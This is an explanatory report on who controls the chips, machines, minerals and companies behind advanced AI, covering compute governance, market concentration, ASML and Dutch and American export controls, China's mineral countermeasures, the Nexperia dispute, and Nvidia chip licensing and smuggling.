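# Who controls the chips, models and companies behind powerful AI

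## What gives an asset or organisation control over AI

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are models, which are large files of numbers called weights. A company trains a model by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both need computing power, or compute, which is produced through a long supply chain where some steps have many suppliers and others have only one. A chokepoint is an input or decision that AI depends on, that few parties control and that is hard to replace.

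### From the refinery to the user

The chip supply chain starts with minerals. Refineries turn ore and industrial by-products into silicon, gallium, graphite and rare earths, which go into chips or into the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies such as Nvidia, in the United States, design chips and send the designs to a factory, usually one belonging to TSMC in Taiwan. The factory prints the circuits onto silicon with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three firms supply high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor into one unit.

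Finished chips go into data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic owns or rents a share of these data centres and uses them to train a model on web text, computer code and examples written by paid specialists. Training produces the model's weights. Before the model has any users, the company chooses whether to sell access over the internet, publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep the model to itself.

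*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with loops rather than a straight line from mineral to user, in which one company can be another's supplier, investor and competitor at once. The map draws on more than 13,000 public documents, from which a language model extracted the ties between about 9,700 organisations. It is most detailed around the 36 model developers from which the search began, and it leaves out private deals. It is most useful here because it records supply, investment, and ownership or control as separate ties.

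Saying that someone "controls" AI can mean that they own an asset, decide how others use it, or have access to it themselves. Different people often hold these forms of control. A start-up that rents a thousand chips has access to them, but the cloud company owns them and can disconnect the start-up. A government that requires an export licence decides which countries the chips may reach, without owning or using them. An investor may hold a large part of a developer's shares but have no vote on what its models do. A thief with a copy of a model's weights has full access to the model and is not accountable to anyone.

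### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Some links in the chain are much easier to control than others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute governable.

Compute is detectable because a large cluster of chips uses as much power as a small town and fills a building visible to satellites. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, large for its time, needed more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Compute is excludable because two people cannot use the same capacity at once, and whoever has the chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, so a rule that binds a few companies can cover almost every advanced chip in the world.

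Data and algorithms are hard to control once published, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues use the existing term "copy problem" for this, and cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Patents, contracts and criminal law help a little, mostly within one country's borders.

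Sastry and colleagues rate a trained model high on concentration, because few organisations can afford to make one, medium on excludability, and low on the other two properties, because it is a file. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen, so a thief or hostile state that obtains the weights can use them without building anything visible by satellite. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips.

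The argument for compute has weaknesses too, and the paper lists several. An owner might hide a data centre underground. Finding a data centre does not reveal which programs it is running. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, and some narrow but dangerous systems, in biology for instance, need few chips anyway.

### Cutting others off and watching what they do

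Political scientists had a theory of this sort of power before anyone applied it to AI. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that global networks grow hubs because each newcomer gains most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with authority over a hub can shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also read what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one watcher could observe everybody.

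Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies have obtained information from SWIFT and used it to cut off other countries. American agencies could also read an enormous amount of foreign internet traffic because so much of it ran through American companies, but the United States had no legal mechanism for ordering those companies to expel another country from the network. Besides a central position in the network, a state needed jurisdiction over the hub and an institution with the power to give the order.

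AI has hubs of the same kind. A cloud company can refuse a customer, and it can see how many chips that customer is running and for how long. No single country holds all of the hubs. In a later Programmable Mutter post, *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell writes that America must get used to other powers having chokepoints of their own, and quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's complaint that China had "cornered the market" in rare earths.

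### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Albert Hirschman introduced it in 1945 while studying how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain leverage over its neighbours.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A market in which one firm has 90% and another has 10% scores 90² + 10² = 8,200. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is about 1.2 for the first market. The Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, which US authorities use to judge mergers, treats any market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms (2,000) is above that threshold, and a market of six (1,667) is below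 it.

The economist Piyush Akimitsu applied the index to the whole chain. The scores below come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and are as of July 2026.

| Step | Largest share | Counted by | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99% | country | 9,804 |
| Graphite processing | China, 93% | country | 8,649 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | country | 8,100 |
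| Cobalt refining | China, 79% | country | 6,241 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | firm | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | firm | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | firm | 4,174 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | firm | 1,410 |
| Use of AI models | top firm, 19% | firm | about 1,150 |

Electricity has no score. Data centres are held back by the queue for grid connections, in which a new American power plant typically waits about five years.

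The figures vary in quality, and Akimitsu labels each one by how directly it was observed. Mineral production comes from the US Geological Survey and most of the chip figures from market-research firms, while the cloud figure uses revenue as a proxy for installed computing capacity. The model figure is the weakest. It comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many competing models, so it misses people who use a company's own app. Where a source grouped small suppliers together, Akimitsu left them out of the calculation, which makes every score a lower bound. In several rows, the score is therefore just the leader's share squared. Packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC has 90% of the market, so the index adds no information beyond that share.

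Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises steeply as one moves from the models back towards the raw materials, away from where competition authorities have been looking. The pattern is real, but it is partly due to counting countries for minerals and firms for models. On OpenRouter, Chinese models had about 66% of the traffic and American models 33%, which gives a concentration score by country of roughly 5,400, higher than the score for memory. Firms are the right unit for questions about prices and customer choice, but countries are the right unit for assessing the risk of an export ban, since one ministry can stop all of a country's exporters at once.

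The paper is more persuasive on how a mineral chokepoint would do harm. A rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add 0.1%, which no buyer would notice. But without any gallium, the manufacturer could not make the chip. The danger is therefore lost supply, which can halt production in a market much larger than the one for the mineral itself.

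Control over minerals such as cobalt and gallium comes mainly from refining capacity, not geology. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt. Gallium has no ore of its own, so refiners recover it while processing aluminium ore. Western plants handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. With enough money and time, others could build alternatives to these chokepoints.

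### What a market share leaves out

A high score does not prove power, as Akimitsu concedes, citing the economist Carl Shapiro. Even a dominant seller has little power over a buyer if new suppliers can enter the market easily or the buyer is itself powerful.

In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026), who studies economic warfare at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that leverage requires more than a dominant share of a market. Substitutes must be unavailable in the short term, and whoever holds the dominant share must be able to hurt the target far more than itself. Medical masks did not meet these conditions for long. The United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China when the pandemic began, and shortages followed, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks and the dependence no longer gave China leverage. Rare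 earths do meet the conditions. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and their magnets in 2024, whereas by one official estimate a 30% cut in the American supply of a single rare earth, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion.

The index also understates differences near the top of the scale. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a country with 95% of an input has far more leverage than one with 85%, because the extra ten percentage points held by others give a target another source of supply. If a single rival holds the rest, the index is 9,050 at a 95% share and 7,450 at 85%, and a regulator would call both markets extremely concentrated. Fishman nevertheless counts Nvidia's share of AI chips, a little over 85%, as a chokepoint for Washington. The two views are compatible if American law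 also reaches the remaining suppliers, but they conflict to the extent that a Chinese supplier can fill the gap.

Low scores can also be misleading. A company with a fifth of the market can still be the only one with a particular model and can decide who gets it. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, names compute, data, foundation models and distribution channels as chokepoints that large technology companies already control.

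### Five questions to ask of any control

Control over AI affects more than prices and trade. If developers lose control of an AI system, someone must be able to halt its training or shut it down. If outsiders want a model in order to attack computer networks or make a weapon, someone must be able to keep it from them. Some researchers also fear AI-enabled coups, in which the people in charge of the strongest systems use them to seize power. In that case, the people who needed to be stopped would control the same chokepoints that had kept outsiders away. A control that reduces one of these dangers may therefore do nothing about another, or make it worse.

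It helps to ask first how long it would take to get round the control. For masks, it took under a year. A rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has spoken of breaking China's hold in two years. ASML's most advanced machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Producing more gallium should be quicker than opening a mine, since existing alumina plants need only add recovery equipment. Even a short delay may matter a lot in AI, where the best model in the world can become ordinary in a year.

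Control depends partly on who may lawfully use the leverage an asset provides. Farrell and Newman argue that a state with leverage over a hub still needs suitable laws and institutions to use it well. SWIFT has its headquarters in the European Union, but the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act only when all its members agreed. American authorities can use merger law to block a deal between cloud companies, but not to control a Chinese refinery. Within a company, legal power depends on who can appoint the directors, who can veto a sale, and what a contract allows a customer to do.

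Controls can also act on training, on running models, or on release. A shortage of chips slows training and limits how many people a developer can serve. Protecting the weights matters only once there is a trained model to steal. A decision to publish the weights is the hardest to reverse, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues doubt that any authority could find all the computers running those copies, so they think rules on the use of AI cannot replace rules on its development.

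Past cases suggest that using control over a supply usually speeds up the development of substitutes, which weakens the control. When Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, Beijing began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips, as Farrell and Newman noted the following year. China's own restrictions had a similar effect. It put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and companies have since announced gallium recovery projects in six countries, including Australia, Canada and the United States. Beijing has eased the ban while keeping the threat of reimposing it. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on exports to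 American military users remains in force, according to the Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A two-month extension gives foreign buyers good reason to keep looking for other suppliers.

Such leverage cannot be used to both deter and weaken a rival with the same chips. Fishman points out that a government should let the rival's dependence grow and hold the threat in reserve if it wants to deter the rival, but cut supplies early if it wants to weaken it.

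Finally, it matters whether a control binds the people who hold it. Most controls restrict only others. An export licence restrains the seller and the foreign buyer, but the government that issues it can still use the chips it keeps at home however it likes. A locked server stops a burglar but not the employee with the key. Accepting limits can be in the holder's own interest. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, show that a dominant power can gain by committing itself to use less coercion, because other countries then have less reason to leave its network. But that reasoning assumes that the others are able to leave. Where they are not, restraint has to come from rules or from the design of the control. For example, Sastry and colleagues discuss dividing authority over the chips so that no party could start a dangerous training run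 alone.

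## ASML and the factories behind advanced chips

ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. A factory coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive film. The machine projects the pattern for one layer of the circuit onto the film, and chemicals then etch that pattern into the wafer. A chip needs dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines.

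Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the newest can print lines about 8 nanometres wide. A laser produces the EUV light by hitting droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning each one into a glowing plasma. Air and glass absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum and reflects off extremely smooth mirrors.

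A factory without EUV can partly compensate by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, used DUV machines this way to make the processor for a 2023 Huawei phone. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, so the factory gets fewer working chips for its money.

### Why only ASML sells the machines

In the early 1990s Canon and Nikon led the lithography market, and ASML was a young company that had come out of the Dutch electronics firm Philips. It began studying EUV in 1997 and had a commercially viable machine only in the late 2010s. In 2012 its customers Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML, which helped pay for the work, and TSMC later helped fix faults in early machines. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and ASML has nearly 5,000 direct suppliers. A rival would need similar suppliers,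 and chipmakers willing to try out unreliable machines.

The United States has had some control over this technology from the start. Much of the basic research came from the US Department of Energy, and ASML needed American approval to use it. ASML also bought Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources, in 2013.

Customers still depend on ASML after delivery. Its engineers provide repairs, software updates and training, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). Without this support, a factory could run on its spare parts for a while, but its output would probably fall as parts wore out and the machines drifted out of adjustment.

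### TSMC and the memory makers

TSMC makes most of the leading AI processors, including Nvidia's, although Samsung and Intel also have EUV machines. Its advantage is largely a higher yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Customers cannot switch quickly because engineers fit each design to one factory's process and may need a year or more to adapt it to another.

TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin slab of silicon with thousands of short connections between them. In 2023 a shortage of packaging capacity held back deliveries of Nvidia's chips.

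The high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They stack thin memory chips and run vertical wires through them, and one faulty chip can spoil a stack. Without this memory, an AI processor sits idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly. Even if a Chinese factory could make excellent processors, it would still need the memory and a way to package the two together.

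### Dutch licences and American rules

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China and needs a Dutch export licence to sell one there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Netherlands began requiring licences for some DUV machines in 2023 and for more in 2024, which brought its policy closer to that of the US.

American law can also apply to goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can need an American licence if American technology, or equipment based on it, was used to make it. The United States used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. A separate rule applies when American parts exceed a set share of a product's value. Both could cover ASML's machines, but when the United States tightened its equipment rules in December 2024 and added high-bandwidth memory to them, it exempted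 the Netherlands and Japan from the broadest provisions because they had controls of their own. It has not substantively updated those rules since, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

As introduced in April 2026, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or Match Act, would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, restrict five named Chinese chip companies, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

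The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text for a committee meeting later that month, sets out the procedure in more detail. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, American agencies would list the "key chokepoint" machines and the factories in China and other countries of concern that make advanced chips. As part of this, they would work out how to tell whether any of those countries makes comparable machines in high volume. Diplomats would meanwhile ask allies to match American controls. If an ally had not done so after 240 days, the Commerce Secretary would have to impose American controls on equipment from that ally, though the Secretary could extend the deadline once by 60 days. The heads of the agencies involved could jointly lift or change those controls if the ally later complied. The law would lapse after five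 years. Stanciuc, writing in November, still gives the deadline as 150 days.

Besides covering new sales, the revised text would require a licence to service equipment in the listed factories, including machines that ASML sold years ago. It covers foreign products with any controlled American content. It also covers those containing a chip presumed to be made with American tools or technology, as almost all modern machines do.

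The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, and its supporters later tied it to the annual defence bill. In early December, Senator Ruben Gallego said the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was then on the way to Washington to argue against it. A ban on sales and servicing would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, Stanciuc reports, and Faisal puts the expected share for 2026 at about a fifth.

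### China's own machines

China can't make the most advanced chips in volume without foreign tools. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a broader claim in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying that without those tools "China can't make their own chips". That is too strong, because Chinese factories already own many foreign DUV machines and Chinese companies have begun to make DUV machines themselves.

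Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that by July 2026 China was producing immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, for limited commercial use. In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. Chinese companies have done much better in etching and deposition, the steps that carve and coat the wafer.

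EUV is further off. By the end of 2025 a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype, with a target of working chips between 2028 and 2030. The prototype had made none by August 2026, according to James. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which it said used 90% Chinese components. The source is still three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Commercial EUV machines use sources of several hundred watts. A dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer, which makes every chip more expensive.

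Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggests that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile. State-backed laboratories also need results to show their funders. These are good reasons to discount the announcements, though the experts who offer them are Korean, and Korean chipmakers compete with China's. The evidence so far is consistent with a delay of years in China's EUV development. DUV is a weaker chokepoint and will weaken further if Chinese output grows.

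Refusing to sell a chipmaker a lithography machine today reduces the supply of chips only after the factory would have installed the machine and brought it into production. Chips already in data centres keep working, so a ban on lithography machines cannot stop a model that is already running.

### How China has answered

China has its own chokepoints in minerals, and it has repeatedly announced new controls within days of a Western move.

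| Western move | Chinese move |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands publishes its licensing rules for DUV machines | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium |
| 2 December 2024: the United States tightens controls on chipmaking tools and memory | 3 December 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: the United States announces broad tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths |
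| 29 September 2025: the United States extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | 9 October 2025: wider rare-earth controls |
| 30 September 2025: the Netherlands intervenes at Nexperia | 4 October 2025: ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites |

The timing does not always prove the motive. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told the Global Times that the gallium controls mainly serve national security. But a licensing regime takes more than a day to draft, so Beijing had probably prepared some of these measures and kept them ready. Beijing introduced the April 2025 licences in response to tariffs rather than chip controls, so holding back on chips would not have prevented them.

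China's October 2025 rare-earth controls copied the American method of restricting foreign-made goods. They applied to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths and added five rare earths to the controlled list, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Beijing suspended them for a year after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licence requirements remain in force for dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets used in electric cars and missiles.

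Nexperia is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and belongs to Wingtech, a partly state-owned Chinese company. It makes cheap, simple chips for cars and household electronics. Dutch officials feared that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and money out of the company. On 30 September 2025 the economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, for the first time since 1952. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or the security of supply, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

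Separately, members of Nexperia's board asked the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam, to look into the company's management. The court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee. The Dutch government (2025) says it had no part in that decision.

Neither step gave anyone in the Netherlands control of the factory in Dongguan, in southern China. Nexperia printed wafers in Hamburg and sent most of them to Dongguan for packaging. When China banned exports from the factory, it cut off about 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe, and several European carmakers ran short. The US and China then struck a trade deal in which China promised to resume supplies. On 19 November, seven weeks after the intervention, the Dutch minister suspended the order, calling the suspension a "constructive step".

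Nexperia has stayed divided since then. It lost control of its Chinese subsidiaries and is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). In November 2026 the court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering in the business, Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) reported. The officials the court put in charge are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

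A state can sometimes use a chokepoint without immediate retaliation. The Netherlands has refused to license exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, and for years China imposed no comparable export ban. But China had no general export-control law until December 2020. Since 2023 it has had the legal means to retaliate and has used them, so a government that restricts chipmaking tools should now expect retaliation. The damage may fall on an unrelated industry, as it did on European carmakers in the Nexperia dispute. That case is an imperfect test, because the Dutch state took powers over a Chinese-owned company instead of refusing a sale, but it shows how quickly a cheap part can become a bargaining tool.

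### Proposals for using the control

Most proposals start with allied agreement. If only American toolmakers stop selling, Dutch and Japanese companies can take their customers, and China still gets its machines. The Match Act's stated goal is to close this gap, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. European officials accept the need for coordination but reject the act's method. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on controls through consultation, IO+ reports. A negotiated rule would probably last longer, since an ally acting under threat has a reason to remove American parts from its products. But it would also take longer to agree on, and the act's drafters worry that China would use any delay to stockpile machines.

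ASML objects to wider limits in either form. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that restricting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has force. A Chinese factory that can buy a reliable Dutch machine has little reason to test a poor domestic one, and a ban gives the domestic maker its first paying customers. The argument is stronger for DUV than for EUV, because China has never been able to buy an EUV machine. It already has a strong reason to develop one, and lifting the ban now would be unlikely to end that effort.

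Controls on components and servicing would work sooner than a ban on new machines. The revised Match Act lists light sources, optics and electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer flat, as parts the agencies should consider. Chinese toolmakers may need such parts for their own machines, so a parts ban could slow the development of substitutes that a machine ban encourages. A servicing ban would disrupt production on machines already in China, and five domestic machines a year would not be enough to replace them soon. But Chinese engineers would learn to repair the machines themselves, and ASML's staff would no longer see how Chinese factories use them.

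New refining and factory capacity would reduce the harm China can do by retaliating. The Netherlands supports a second EU Chips Act, and in September 2026 Nexperia agreed to make and package chips with Tata Electronics in India. By withholding supplies, China speeds up the development of substitutes, which benefits Western buyers. But Beijing can suspend its controls and let cheap supplies return before a new plant has recovered its costs, just as cheap Chinese gallium forced European producers to close in the past. A new refinery may therefore need a guaranteed buyer or a minimum price.

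Europe could also use ASML as leverage against both Washington and Beijing. A 2023 EU law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, allows the bloc to restrict exports in response to economic pressure, and no chipmaker could replace an EUV machine in the short term. But the machines use American light sources, which Washington could withhold in retaliation. TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which once helped pay to create the first supplier, would also have a reason to fund a second. The threat would be most useful if Europe never had to carry it out. So far, the Dutch government has demanded only the right to decide for itself what Dutch companies may sell to China.

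## Nvidia's chips: export licences, smuggling and location tracking

A ban on finished chips takes effect at once, unlike a ban on the machines that make them. The United States has restricted sales of both to China since October 2022. Its chip rules mainly affect Nvidia, and it has rewritten them several times, partly because buyers and sellers found ways round them.

### From the A100 to the H20

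On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, announced the first limits. It wanted to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance. The law firm Gibson Dunn called the result an "effective embargo" in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022).

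Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed an export licence only if it reached two thresholds, one for how fast it calculates and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, so the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor but a slower connection to other chips. It later sold a similarly slowed version of the H100 as the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

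The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection threshold and covered Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS also used the document to answer comments on the first version. A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take over the sales that American companies lost. Another commenter wanted more notice of new rules, and BIS replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

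The rules measure speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives nearly the same score (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which depend on skipping zeros in the data, but these don't count towards TPP.

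| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | restricted from October 2022 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | restricted in April 2025, then allowed for a fee |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | licences normally refused |

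A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence whatever its size. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* also lists lower thresholds of 2,400 and 1,600, which apply together with limits on performance density (TPP divided by chip area). The density limits stop a company from splitting the same power across many small chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to have a TPP just under 2,400 and a density low enough to avoid the other limits. But the H20 kept very fast memory, which made it much better at inference than would be expected from its TPP.

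### Licences for a fee

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, which cost the company about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. The administration changed its mind in July. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and offered to allow sales of the H200, a chip with almost seven times the H20's TPP, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Before then, BIS presumed it would refuse an H200 licence. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.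 The H200 is well inside both limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800, while AMD's MI325X is only just under the TPP limit.

Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers. Total sales of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has sold for use in the United States since launch. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000. Nvidia cannot use this route to sell models made specially for China, like the H20, because a chip with no American sales has a quota of zero.

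Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, and the exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and list any customers in China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely. A cloud company renting out the chips needs BIS's approval to pass on model weights trained on them to a customer the application didn't name. Much of this depends on information from the buyer. BIS can check how many chips Nvidia has sold in the United States, but it has no easy way to see how a Chinese data centre is using its chips or whether someone has copied model weights.

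An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, and it must do so in the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States before they can go to China, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff when they enter. The tariff applies only to chips in two narrow performance bands. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists these as 14,000 to 17,500 TPP, which includes the H200, and 20,800 to 21,100 TPP, which includes the MI325X.

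The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains why the legality of this tariff is doubtful. The tariff law lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security, but this tariff exempts most chips that stay in the country and seems designed to raise money from those that leave. The export-control law forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. Supporters can reply that the tariff might cover some chips used at home and would not apply to chips made in America for China. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees, and Nvidia and AMD have little reason to bring a case, since paying the tariff gives them access to a large market.

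The new policy led to no H200 sales at first. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Chinese policy was part of the reason. Mayer Brown cites reports that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. Beijing had also discouraged purchases of the H20. Washington can therefore block these sales by refusing a licence, but granting one doesn't ensure that Chinese companies will buy the chips.

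### How chips reach China without a licence

A smuggler typically sets up a company in a country where the chips are legal, such as Malaysia. The company imports them openly, changes the labels, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes this method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

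Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Transformer notes that the Financial Times later found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Assuming $50,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that is 20,000 chips in a quarter, or 80,000 a year at that rate. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, but both suggest a large trade.

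Prosecutors have dealt with a small part of the smuggling. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for DeepSeek. In Texas, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The US Justice Department announced those pleas on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump announced he would allow H200 sales to China. BIS has few staff for this work. Its 2026 budget, Mayer Brown reports, set aside at least $10 million for enforcing the rules on advanced chips. That is about 1% of the value that the Financial Times traced in one quarter.

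Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed. On a visit to Taiwan in May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of the problem, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

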